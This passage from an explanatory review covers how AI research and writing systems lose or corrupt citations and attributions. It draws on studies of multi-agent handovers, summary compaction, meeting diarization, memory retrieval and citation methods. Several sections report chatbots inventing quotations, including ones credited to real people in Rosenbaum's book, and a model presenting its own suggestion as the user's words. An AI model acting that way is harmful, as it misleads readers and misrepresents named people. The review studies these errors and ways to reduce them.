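| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |

The original's recall is higher here than the 58.7% reported earlier because this figure covers 50 questions instead of 20. Report quality barely changed with either fix.

The gains in recall, each about 5 points, may be due to chance. If the results were independent, the standard error of each difference would be 5 to 6 points. All versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might be more precise, but standard errors were published only for each version separately. The evidence that extracts improved precision is somewhat stronger: the gain is 6.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.6.

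The added instruction seems to have replaced some missing citations with inadequate ones. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%, so the other two kinds of citation error rose from 22% to 47%. The researchers' share of all errors also rose, from 14.8% to 23.0%, as one would expect if orchestrator errors had been hiding some of the researchers' errors.

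### Weaker models or more stages?

The agents in these systems used models of different capability. AI-Q ran its orchestrator on GPT-5.2 and its researchers on Nemotron Nano 30B, a small open model. MS-Agent used GPT-5 nano for searching, GPT-5 mini for research and writing, and GPT-5 for the orchestrator. High error rates among the researcher agents could therefore come from their weaker models rather than the number of stages.

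TrajectoryKit supports this explanation. It used the small model gpt-oss-20b throughout, and hallucinations were the most common error at every stage. Its single-page summaries also had more errors than GPT-5 nano's (14.9% against 0.9%).

The task evidently matters as well as the strength of the model. Within MS-Agent, GPT-5 nano made almost no errors when it summarized single pages, while the stronger GPT-5 mini made errors in 61.6% of its sentences when it combined notes into a draft. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on model capability is observational, and that a proper test would run the same model in every role.

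Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, separated the two factors for simple copying. Each agent had to pass on all twelve facts in a message, such as who was responsible for a task. After six handovers, a strong model (DeepSeek-v4-flash) had preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format, while a very small model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) had preserved 61–82%. On average, the strong model preserved at least 99.5% per handover and the small one 92–97%.

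Faithful copying also preserves errors. When Zeng replaced a name with a false one after the third handover, the false name survived to the end in 83–100% of the weak model's chains. A wrong citation would probably survive too.

Zeng did not test selecting, shortening and combining text, which research and writing agents in a real system have to do. Zeng cites another study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that such collapses occur when stages transform the content or the model is weak.

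Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied where the loss occurs when agents have to shorten what they pass on, using 56 small simulated worlds with hidden rules. Either one agent played eight times and remembered everything, or eight agents in a chain played once each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain, losing 19–48% of the benefit of a full history.

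The losses occurred mainly because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. Changing agents did not cause them, since a chain in which each agent received the full record did as well as a single agent. On the worlds with the largest losses, writing each note from the full record recovered 70–82% of the loss without making the notes longer. Stronger models still had losses, but on harder worlds.

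Liu measured how well agents passed on rules they had worked out, not citations. The results still fit the pattern in AI-Q and suggest the same remedy of giving each agent the original text instead of a summary of a summary. For some kinds of output, Anthropic similarly advises having subagents save their work to files and pass the lead agent a reference, which limits what the company calls a "game of telephone".

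### Repeated edits to one document

A document can also deteriorate when a model rewrites it many times. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers and recipes. They paired each edit with another that reversed it. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per category and then merge the files back together. A model that made no errors would restore the original.

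After 20 edits, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Splitting and merging, which resemble the work of researchers and writers, were among the hardest operations for GPT-5.2.

Rare failures, each lowering the score by at least 10 points in one round trip, caused about 80% of the damage. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after the first round trip and 71.5% after ten. If it had kept losing content at the first trip's rate, it would have ended at 56%. Multiplying one stage's survival rate across all stages can therefore overstate the final loss.

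Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Laban and colleagues did not score citations separately, but altering one would be worse than deleting it, because readers can see that a marker is missing but not that its number has changed. They report rapid progress, with OpenAI's models improving from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. The newest one they tested dates from March 2026, so current models may do better.

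### Summaries that replace the documents

A single agent can also hand work to itself. As its context window fills, many systems replace the earlier text with a summary, a step called *compaction*. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now routine and usually happens well before the window is full. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) warns that prose summaries erase the record of where information came from, and that the agent can't detect errors from the summary alone.

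Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 26,881 entries in summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while working in simulated apps. Up to 17.9% had no basis in the apps' output or the previous summary. Most of these were the model's own plans and interpretations, which the agent could not later distinguish from observed facts. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry.

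Only 3.4% of the entries listed as exact identifiers lacked a source. If the same is true of web addresses, compaction will rarely invent one. It could still omit an address or attach it to the wrong claim, which this test did not measure.

Short summaries also tend to keep a fact and drop the words that qualify it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, studied handovers in which facts came with remarks such as "Alex told me this privately" and "not confirmed". They scored each remark from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). The average fell from about 0.80 in summaries of unlimited length to 0.57 in summaries of at most 25 words, while the facts survived almost completely. The study is about privacy, but "Alex told me" is an attribution, and a citation marker is just as easy to cut when space is short.

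A separate label can preserve information about the type of source a claim came from. In Jiao and colleagues' experiments on repeated claims, GPT-4o identified 97 of 100 weak origins when asked about them directly. When it answered from its own prose briefing without the original pages, it called the claim established in 76 of 100 cases. Adding the model's own label for the type of source reduced this to 3 cases.

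But the label has to be right. When the researchers used a weaker model to supply the labels, the answering models described the claim as established in 159 of the 164 cases with a wrong label and in none of the 236 with a correct one. Each handover carried only one claim, so these experiments don't show whether the labels would stay with the right claims in a long report.

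## Statements and quotations assigned to the wrong person

In May 2026, the media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth. Within days, the New York Times reported that it contained invented and misattributed quotations. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. Rosenbaum (2026) writes in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that 26 quotations failed scrutiny.

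*Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times report, describes five of the bad quotations in enough detail to classify them. Three were invented. Rosenbaum's book attributed one to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who said she "never said that", and two to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who said they weren't in her book and were also wrong. The fourth combined the philosopher Lee McIntyre's own words with a phrase he didn't recall using. Meredith Broussard did say the fifth, but in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book of hers that Rosenbaum cited.

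A reporter chose the five examples, so they can't show what kinds of error the other 21 are. Harbinger's podcast notes, *Steven Rosenbaum* (2026), mention about 20 AI-fabricated quotations. About six of the 26 might therefore have been altered or misattributed, or the figure of 20 might be a looser count of the same errors.

Rosenbaum writes that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. This could explain McIntyre's half-real quotation, but it explains Swisher's less well, because she disowned hers entirely. Some 30 people worked on the book, according to Harbinger, and they missed these errors. Rosenbaum says the team caught obvious mistakes, such as dead links, but some errors that read smoothly got through.

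Invented quotations can be hard to spot because they often match the person's opinions. McIntyre said that the quotations the Times had flagged agreed with his work, and that the phrase he didn't recognize might have been acceptable without quotation marks. In a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2026), a writer describes interviews that Google's Gemini made up, with answers close to the writer's real views. A paraphrase of those views could be correct, but the quotations were false because the writer never said those words.

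### Four ways to get the speaker wrong

The examples in the table are invented and again involve the blood-pressure drug and the critic who called its effect "too small to justify the price".

| Error | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Real quotation, wrong speaker | "The trial's lead researcher called the effect 'too small to justify the price.'" |
| Invented words, real person | "The critic called the trial 'a waste of public money.'" |
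| Participants confused | Ann promises in a meeting to send the trial data, and the summary says that Ben promised. |
| Model's own words given to someone else | The model suggests a lower dose. Later it tells the user, "As you said, a lower dose would be safer." |

Broussard's quotation fits none of these rows because the book named the right speaker but the wrong work. Restating an opinion as fact is also a separate error, because it drops the speaker instead of naming the wrong one.

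### Naming the author of a real quotation

In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 11 models could name the author of a quotation. Models recognize famous authors more easily, so the researchers matched authors across demographic groups by the number of Google results for their names. One dataset has 7,964 quotations from 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The other has 7,656 quotations from 3,324 Asian, Black, Latino and White authors.

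The models answered without web search, and with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. When asked directly for the author, the strongest models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right person for about 25–27% of quotations in the first dataset and 21–23% in the second. At least six of the 11 models scored below 10% on both. In the first dataset, GPT-5.1 and Claude were about 10 percentage points more accurate on quotations from White men than on those from any other group.

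The researchers also asked the models to briefly summarize the context in which each quotation was written, without asking who wrote it. The models often left the author out. For example, GPT-5.1 could name Alice Walker as the author of one quotation when asked directly, but didn't mention her in its summary. The table shows how often three models named nobody.

| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
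| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.4% | 65.6% | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.8% | 36.0% | 35.5% | 40.3% |

Leaving the author out is sometimes better. Averaged over the four groups, GPT-5.1 named someone for about 42% of the quotations, the right person for only 13% and the wrong person for about 29%. Kimi K2.5 named the right person slightly more often, for 16.4%, but it named someone for about 66%, and the wrong person for about 49%.

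Berman and colleagues call the omission of an author *suppression*. The word suggests that the model has learned the author's name but leaves it out. The table can't establish this, because a model that never learned the name would also omit it. They therefore repeated the test with prompts that listed five quotations and their authors, including the quotation being tested.

Most of the gaps between groups shrank. GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author for 3.6–4.6% of quotations in all four groups. Some other models still showed large gaps. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, failed for 15.3% of quotations by White men and 26.4% of those by Black women. In the second dataset, GPT-5.1 failed for 4.2% of quotations by White authors, 4.8% by Black authors and 12.1% by Asian authors. These failures include both wrong names and missing ones.

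Matching authors by fame doesn't fully explain the gaps, because two authors' names can appear equally often online while one's quotations appear far more often in the training data. The gaps are real for these quotations, but some of them may reflect how often people repeat each quotation with its author's name.

### Labelling the speakers in a meeting

A model that summarizes a meeting depends on other software to identify the speakers first. That software usually begins with *diarization*, which divides the recording into stretches of speech by anonymous speakers, such as "speaker A". A second program compares each voice with stored samples, called *voiceprints*, to recognize the same people in later meetings.

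Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested eight systems on 129 office meetings involving 12 people, and on recordings of dinner parties. They scored each transcript by comparing the words credited to each speaker with the words that person really said:

error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number missing, *I* the number added, and *N* the number of words spoken. The usual version of this score matches labels to people separately for each recording, but Vispute and colleagues used a single match for the whole collection.

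Suppose Ann and Ben each speak 100 words in each of two meetings, and the software transcribes every word correctly. It labels Ann "speaker A" and Ben "speaker B" on Monday, then swaps the labels on Tuesday. The usual error score is 0% because it matches labels to people separately for each meeting. If each label has to refer to the same person in both meetings, one day's labels are wrong and the score is about 50%. An assistant that relied on the labels would attribute half of Ben's statements to Ann.

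The best system, ThyVoice, had an average error rate of 47.1% across clean recordings, recordings with added noise, and the dinner parties, and the next best averaged 54.8%. ThyVoice belongs to Foyer, the company behind the study. The error rates include misheard and missing words, so they don't mean that systems gave half of all words to the wrong person. The recordings were also difficult, with a single audio channel and people talking over each other for about 30% of the speech.

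An early mistake can also affect later meetings. If two people talk at once while the software is making a voiceprint, the sample may contain both voices and match either person from then on. Vispute and colleagues note that this is why processing the meetings in a different order can change the score. They don't report whether errors became more common from the first meeting to the last, so the study isn't evidence of attribution drift.

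### Two people with the same name

Personal assistants often save facts from conversations and add a few of them to later prompts. Suppose a user types "the standup with Alex is at" and the assistant has saved meeting times for two people called Alex. If it retrieves both, the model may complete the sentence with the wrong Alex's time.

Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, checked prompts for facts about the wrong person before any model wrote an answer. They put ten conversations from LoCoMo, a public collection of long dialogues, into one memory store and asked about speakers who shared a first name with somebody in another conversation. In 54.3% of cases, the prompt contained a fact from the other person's conversation. Keeping only facts linked to the named participant cut this to 30.1%. The filter couldn't separate two people who were both recorded only as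 "john".

On LoCoMo, the filter didn't remove useful facts, because the questions were about the speakers themselves. It did much worse when users asked about someone outside the conversation. Deng and Sinchaisri measured this on synthetic messages, where they also tried a rule that estimates which person the user means:

score(e) = present(e) + linked(e) + 0.25 × 2^(−days/30)

P(e) = exp(score(e) / 0.5) / Σ exp(score(e′) / 0.5)

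The sum covers every person *e′* who fits the name. "Present" is 1 if person *e* is taking part in the conversation and 0 otherwise. "Linked" measures how strongly the store connects *e* with the people taking part, and "days" is the time since the latest fact about *e*. If the user is writing to one of two people named Alex, the store has new facts about both, and neither has other links, their scores are 1.25 and 0.25. The rule gives the Alex the user is writing to a probability of 88% and removes facts about the other.

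| Rule | Prompts with a fact about the wrong person | Facts about absent people still found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 12.1% | 98.5% |
| Participant filter | 0% | 2.0% |
| Most probable person | 3.2% | 98.5% |

The 12.1% error rate is for all 1,200 requests, most of which involved no shared name. All 145 errors occurred in the 223 ambiguous requests, where the error rate was 65%. In 94 of these errors, the correct fact ranked first and a fact about the other person appeared lower in the list, so checking only the top result would have missed them.

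Retrieval also failed when the store did not contain the answer. In a test of 60 such requests, every system without a rule for declining returned another person's value. This is a likely cause of misattribution, because the model then receives one plausible fact and no correct one to compare it with.

A wrong fact in the prompt doesn't always appear in the answer. When Deng and Sinchaisri gave two small models 154 prompts containing outdated facts, one model repeated an outdated fact in 45 answers and the other in 67. Storing ten unrelated conversations together probably also creates more name clashes than one person's assistant would face. The 54.3% rate applies to questions about people with shared names, not to ordinary use.

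The rule for choosing the most probable person doesn't work for the two Johns, because it needs a separate entry for each. Giving every speaker a permanent ID when the system saves a fact would create those entries, but only if the software had recognized the speaker correctly.

### How people judge where a memory came from

People also forget who told them something, or whether anyone did. In 1993, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out *source monitoring*, the main psychological theory of how people judge where a memory came from. According to the theory, people infer the source from the memory's qualities, such as how vivid it is and what else they remember about the occasion, because the memory has no label that names its source.

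*Reality monitoring* is the part of source monitoring that distinguishes what a person perceived from what they imagined, such as whether they locked the door or only thought about locking it. A memory of a real event tends to have more sensory detail, while a memory of an imagined event retains more traces of the thinking that produced it. Both are only clues, so a person can mistake a vividly imagined event for a real one.

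### The word-pair experiments

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test of reality monitoring for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In some trials, the model received two related words and had to copy the second. In others, it received one word and had to supply a second itself. The model then had to say whether the second word came from the user or itself.

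When the question came straight after each pair, every model identified all of its own words correctly, but accuracy for the user's words ranged from 47.9% to 100%. Many of the mistakes began with a copying error. The smallest Gemma model sometimes wrote a different word from the one it had been given, and was then much more likely to get the source wrong.

In each conversation of the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs, then answered the same number of questions about them. The table shows the average accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

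| | User's words | Model's own words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| Feedback after each answer | 56.5% | 56.7% |

Ranjan and colleagues conclude that delay gives outside words an advantage, as the human theory predicts, but a habit of answering "the user" would produce the same pattern. Without feedback, the two figures average only 57%, and one version of Gemma misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 conversations.

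The standard way to separate ability from habit is a measure called *d′*:

d′ = z(own words called "mine") − z(user's words called "mine")

The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A model that calls 40% of each kind of word "mine" scores 0, because it can't tell them apart. A model that scores 2 classifies about 84% of each kind correctly, if it doesn't favour either answer. Without feedback, most of the models scored about 0. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 2.01 in the shorter conversations and 1.62 in the longer ones.

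Llama's drop in performance is a sign of drift, but the task was to tell two speakers apart, not to cite documents. The test covered only two lengths, and only one model could do the task well, so the result offers little evidence of how fast such errors grow.

Telling the models whether each answer was right led the smallest Gemma model to reverse its answers, with a *d′* of −0.95 in the shorter conversations. It raised Llama's *d′* to 2.28 but made its confidence misleading. Llama had only a 34% chance of being more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

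### Where the comparison with people holds

The models' errors resemble human ones in two ways. People in these tests tend to mistake imagined words for words they were shown, and most of the models likewise attributed too many of their own words to the user. People were also as confident in their wrong answers about imagined words as in their right ones, and after a delay the models' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

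People do much better than guessing on similar tasks, but most of these models did not. Closely related words create false memories in people, because a word that comes easily to mind feels familiar, whereas related pairs made the models' copying slightly more accurate.

The largest difference is that a person relies on a fading memory, while a model normally has the whole conversation in its context window, including who wrote each message. The model could in principle look the answer up, so its failure to do so is closer to misreading a page than to forgetting, provided the early messages were still there. Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at their software's default, and a short limit could have cut off some of the words before the models had to identify them.

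Looking up the answer was also harder than it sounds, because the model copied the user's words into its own messages, alongside words of its own. To find a word's source, it had to check whether the word had appeared earlier in a message from the user. A model has the same problem when it rereads its draft of a long report, which mixes facts it copied from sources with conclusions it reached itself.

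### How a model tells its own messages from others'

A chatbot's model receives the conversation as one continuous text. The software puts a *role label* before each message to mark whether it came from the user, the model (usually called the "assistant"), or the developer's instructions (the "system" message). Whether the model uses these labels depends on its training.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested this on 25 open models by giving the same message each of the three labels in turn. The model hadn't written the message in any version, so its style offered no clue. The researchers describe the model's internal activation for the message as a sum:

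activation = content + own-message mark + everything else

The mark is present only if the message has the assistant label. A model without a mark cannot recognize its own messages, and having one does not guarantee that the model will use it.

In 13 of the 25 models, activations for the assistant version were clearly separate from those for the other two versions. Seven of these 13 models could also identify their own messages. For example, when asked who wrote a message, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 if the message had the assistant label and at most 0.07 otherwise. None of the other 12 models could identify their own messages. If this ability were unrelated to the separation in activations, the chance of such a result would be 0.4%.

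Li and colleagues tested whether the mark causes recognition by editing the activations of six of these models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. Replacing the mark on the model's own message with the values for a user's message cut the rate of "you" answers to 7% or less in every case. Adding the mark to a user's message made the models claim it as their own more often, by amounts ranging from slight to complete. Accuracy on questions unrelated to the source, such as what the last number in the message was, stayed at 93% or higher.

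The mark also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, the writer of one message announced that they had chosen a secret number. The model should invite the user to guess if it had "written" that message, and otherwise should guess the number itself. In every version of the game that the models could play properly, at least one of the edits pushed the model toward the wrong role, as the researchers had predicted.

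This mark is simpler than binding, which has to link each of many facts to its own document. It separates the model's messages from everyone else's, but the difference between user and system messages was much weaker. Role labels are also too coarse to identify every speaker. If a user pastes in a colleague's email, the whole message gets the user label, and only the email's wording can show the model that somebody else wrote it.

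## Methods that tie each claim to a source as it is written

To link claims to documents, a system has to choose its evidence before, during or after it writes each sentence, and the order affects which errors it can make. Knowing who wrote a message does not provide these links. The examples again use the fictional blood-pressure drug, with its two trials (sources 1 and 2) and news article (source 3).

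### Writing text and citations together

In the simplest design, the model writes the answer and the citation markers in one pass. Suppose software numbers every sentence in the three sources. In source 1, sentence 3 gives the number of adults in the larger trial, and sentence 12 gives its result. The model should write, "In a trial of 400 adults, the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points [3][12]." But it could instead cite sentence 52, which might be in source 2.

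Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, trained two open models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, to cite this way. The models can cite one sentence or a range such as [6-8]. The training required thousands of answers with good citations, which the researchers produced in four steps:

1. A language model, GLM-4, reads a long document, writes a question about it and answers the question.
2. A search program uses each sentence of the answer to find relevant chunks of the document, each 128 tokens long. GLM-4 then adds citations to these chunks.
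3. GLM-4 picks out the supporting sentences from each cited chunk and its neighbours.
4. Software discards the example if fewer than 20% of the answer's statements have a citation.

This produced 44,600 examples. To score the trained models, Zhang and colleagues combined citation precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, *citation F1*:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A report with a recall of 60% and a precision of 75% has an F1 of 67%. The table shows average results on questions and summaries based on long documents.

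| Model | Citation F1 | Average length of a cited passage, in tokens | Answer quality with citations | Answer quality without citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 220 | 69.4 | 78.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.2 | 132 | 77.6 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard version | 19.7 | 100 | 52.1 | 60.2 |
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | 85 | 71.7 | 67.6 |

Asking a standard model to cite made its answers worse, but training a model on cited answers did not. LongCite-8B, which was trained this way, scored 71.7 for answer quality, compared with 67.6 for a model trained from the same base on the same answers without citations. Of the 9-billion-parameter versions, the one trained without citations drew more heavily on the beginning of the document. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing sentence numbers helps a model keep track of which parts it has covered.

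GPT-4o was the judge for all these scores. Human judges agreed that both LongCite models cited better than GLM-4, but they did not assess GPT-4o's citations, so LongCite-8B's lead over GPT-4o depends on GPT-4o's own grading.

LongCite's training data also limit what its citations show about where a statement came from. GLM-4 wrote every training answer before the search for its citations began. The examples therefore taught the models to cite sentences that match a statement, whether or not the statement came from those sentences.

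### Selecting the evidence first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the order. For the blood-pressure drug, their method would work like this:

1. The model copies out useful passages, such as "400 adults" and "8 points on average" from source 1 and "60 adults" and "12 points" from source 2. Software searches the documents for each passage and drops any that it can't find.
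2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence it plans to write.
3. The model writes a sentence from each group, and the passages in the group become the sentence's citations.

At each step, the model looks for the most probable next sentence given the sentences so far and the next group of passages:

choose s(i+1) to maximize p( s(i+1) | s(1), …, s(i), C(i+1) )

Here *s* stands for a sentence and *C* for a group of passages. Including the earlier sentences makes the text flow better. Without them, about 30% of the 113 sentences the researchers examined became less cohesive.

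This method prevents citations to invented sources, because the software deletes any passage that is not in the documents. The model can still merge claims from different sources. If it groups "400 adults" from one trial with "12 points" from another, it will probably write a false sentence and cite two real passages for it. A careful reader could at least see that the passages come from different trials.

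The method also doesn't restrict the model to the selected passages, because the model still sees the text around them. Human judges found 109 sentences that their cited passages did not fully support. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the cited passage or in the next one.

The judges compared an early Gemini model using this method with the same model prompted to cite whole documents.

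| | Citing whole documents | Selecting evidence first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers: sentences with full support | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Answers: time to check | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Summaries: sentences with full support | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Summaries: time to check | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |

The summaries may have been just as accurate despite their lower support. Judges had an average of 844 tokens per sentence in which to find support when whole documents were cited, compared with 75 when selected passages were cited. The shorter citations made checking 41–53% faster.

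For these tests, Slobodkin and colleagues used a version in which the model planned and wrote all the sentences in one call. The citations came from the model's plan, so they were right only if the model followed it. Writing each sentence in a separate call ties the text more closely to its passages but is slower and costs more. Giving AI-Q's orchestrator source extracts instead of notes, as described earlier, also lets the writer work more directly from the original text.

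### Adding citations to finished text

A system can also write the whole answer first and then look for a source for each sentence. In *Think Before You Attribute*, Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2025) describe such a system, later named SAFE. A simple classifier first uses 24 features of a sentence, such as its length, reading difficulty and number of names, to predict whether it needs no source, one source or several. The system then turns the sentence and the available quotations into vectors and picks the quotation, or pair of quotations, closest in meaning to the sentence.

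For the sentence about the 400-person trial, the closest quotation should be the result in source 1. But the news article reports the same result in everyday language, which might be closer to the model's wording, and the system would then produce a second-hand citation. It could also pick the wrong trial, because "lowered blood pressure by 8 points" and "lowered blood pressure by 12 points" are very similar.

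Invented claims are a more serious problem. If an answer contains the sentence "The drug halved the number of strokes" and no source mentions strokes, the system still returns the closest quotation. Batista and colleagues saw this when they matched a partly invented ChatGPT summary to the paper it summarized. The system attached the invented sentences to seemingly random passages. A minimum similarity score would block some of these matches, but a false claim can closely resemble a real quotation.

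When the system could choose pairs, predicting the number of sources raised the share of correctly attributed sentences from 39% to 76% on a dataset that the researchers had cleaned by hand. Without the prediction, the system chose pairs too often. On two uncleaned datasets, the share was only 54–56% even with the prediction. Some of that gap comes from mistakes in the original labels, such as three citations for the simple statement that Scotland's national dish is haggis.

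### Does the timing matter?

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. They tested four methods of each type on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B for all but one of the eight methods. *Coverage* is the share of the dataset's correct citations that appear in the answer. *Correctness* combines precision and recall as F1 does. The table shows the main results they highlight, as percentages.

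| Dataset | While writing: coverage | While writing: correctness | Afterwards: coverage | Afterwards: correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALCE (general questions) | 37 | 21 | 75 | 42 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65 | 12 | 78 | 12 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97 | 27 | 99 | 26 |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 27 | 94 | 74 | 75 |

Saxena and colleagues report that citing afterwards consistently gives more coverage, while citing during writing gives more precision. In these figures, only FEVER clearly shows this trade-off. On ALCE, citing afterwards was better on both measures, and on the other two datasets correctness was almost equal.

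To illustrate the FEVER trade-off, suppose 100 claims each need one citation, and treat correctness as the share of citations that are right. Citing while writing would give about 29 citations, 2 of them wrong. Citing afterwards would give about 99, 25 of them wrong. Readers might prefer the shorter list if they can't check the citations, and the longer one if they will check them all.

However, the FEVER scores don't quite fit their definitions. A correctness of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%, but coverage, which has almost the same definition as recall, was only 27%. Perhaps the correctness score excluded claims the model didn't cite a source for.

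The methods compared also differed in ways other than when they add citations. The most advanced method for citing afterwards repeatedly searches for evidence and verifies its citations, while its counterpart for citing during writing relies on written reasoning. In some tests, search had a larger effect than timing. On FEVER, adding retrieval raised the correctness of citing during writing from 27% to 77%.

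*LongCite* compares citing during writing with citing afterwards, using the same model, GLM-4, throughout. When the model had to find supporting sentences in the whole document, its citation F1 was 65.4 if it cited while writing and 57.3 if it cited afterwards. Limiting the later search to relevant chunks raised the F1 for citing afterwards to 65.8. Citing during writing also reduced answer quality by about 5%, while citing afterwards left the answers unchanged. The better method therefore depends on how well the system can search the documents.

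Retrieving evidence before writing can also leave out too much of the source. GLM-4 reached the highest citation F1, 79.1, when it received only about 40 retrieved sentences and cited them as it wrote. But its summaries of government reports then scored 29.0 for quality, compared with 65.9 when it received the full report. Having less material made good citations easier to produce, but it was not enough for a summary.

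### Combining the marker with other signals

Buchmann and Gurevych developed CITENTION, which uses the model's marker as only one of several clues to the right source. It gives each document *s* a weighted sum of scores:

score(s) = w₁ · marker(s) + w₂ · attention(s) + w₃ · search(s) + b

The marker score is the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the tokens of the marker, or 0 if it did not cite the document. The search score measures how well the document matches the question and answer. The attention score adds up the attention that flows from the answer to the document:

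attention(s) = Σ_d θ_d · (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j A_d(i, j)

*A_d(i, j)* is head *d*'s attention from answer token *i* to document token *j*, *n* is the number of answer tokens, and *θ_d* is the head's weight. The full version of CITENTION uses three ways of weighting the heads and two search methods, for six scores in all. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training examples.

Suppose the model gives the 8-point result but cites source 2. With invented weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and a constant of 0, the other scores could correct the mistake.

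| Source | Marker | Attention | Search | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (correct trial) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 2 (wrong trial) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.47 |
| 3 (news article) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.27 |

The next table shows real results, with two averages in each cell. The first is the percentage of needed documents that the method cited on CiteControl, for questions the model answered correctly. The second is the percentage of statements that the citations supported on two other datasets, covering questions about scientific papers and summaries of government reports. The method in the attention column selects the 16 or 32 heads that best identify relevant documents.

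| Model | Markers alone | Attention alone | Search alone | All combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 78.7 / 52.7 | 87.3 / 76.3 | 85.0 / 71.7 | 91.7 / 74.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 76.9 / 44.9 | 84.8 / 81.2 | 85.2 / 74.1 | 90.9 / 80.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 89.3 / 55.9 | 74.5 / 61.7 | 85.5 / 54.9 | 93.8 / 60.5 |

The combination always beat the markers, but attention alone did slightly better on the other two datasets. Attention was much less useful for Qwen on CiteControl, so a method that works for one family of models may work poorly for another.

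Some of the gain on CiteControl may come from citing more documents. The test allowed each method one more citation than the question needed. CITENTION always used the full allowance, while models writing their own markers often stopped before reaching it. In deployment, the number of documents a question needs would also be unknown.

CITENTION needs access to a model's attention scores, so outsiders can't use the full version with closed commercial models.

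### Removing sources to measure their influence

A direct way to test whether a source affected an answer is to remove it and see whether the model becomes less likely to write the same answer. *ContextCite* (2024) calls the general problem *context attribution*. It starts from the probability that a model will write a response *R*, given the context *C* and the question *Q*:

p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × …

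Each *r* is one token of the response. A response of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of about 0.60. In the simplest version of the test, the influence of a source is the drop in this probability after its removal:

influence(s) = p(R | C, Q) − p(R | C without s, Q)

Removing one source at a time can miss an important source if another one contains the same information. Suppose the probability of the sentence about the 8-point result is 0.60 with all three sources. Without source 1, it might fall only to 0.55, because the news article reports the same result. Without the article, it might be 0.59. Without both, it might fall to 0.02. The test therefore also has to remove sources in combination. The model has to process the context again for each combination, which is slow for long documents.

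AT2 is one of the attention methods in CITENTION. During training, it removes documents at random, records how the probability of the original response changes, and learns to predict that change from the model's attention. After training, it can estimate a document's influence without removing anything.

Buchmann and Gurevych tested whether documents with high AT2 scores made good citations. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AT2 scored 82.5% on CiteControl and 76.4% on the other datasets, compared with 78.7% and 52.7% for the markers. For Qwen3-32B, it scored 74.6% on CiteControl, compared with 89.3% for the markers. These figures measure whether the cited document supports the claim, so a low score doesn't mean the estimate of influence was wrong. For example, the critic in source 3 might lead the model to describe the drug more cautiously, even though that source doesn't support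 the exact sentence the model writes.

### Exact positions and copied records

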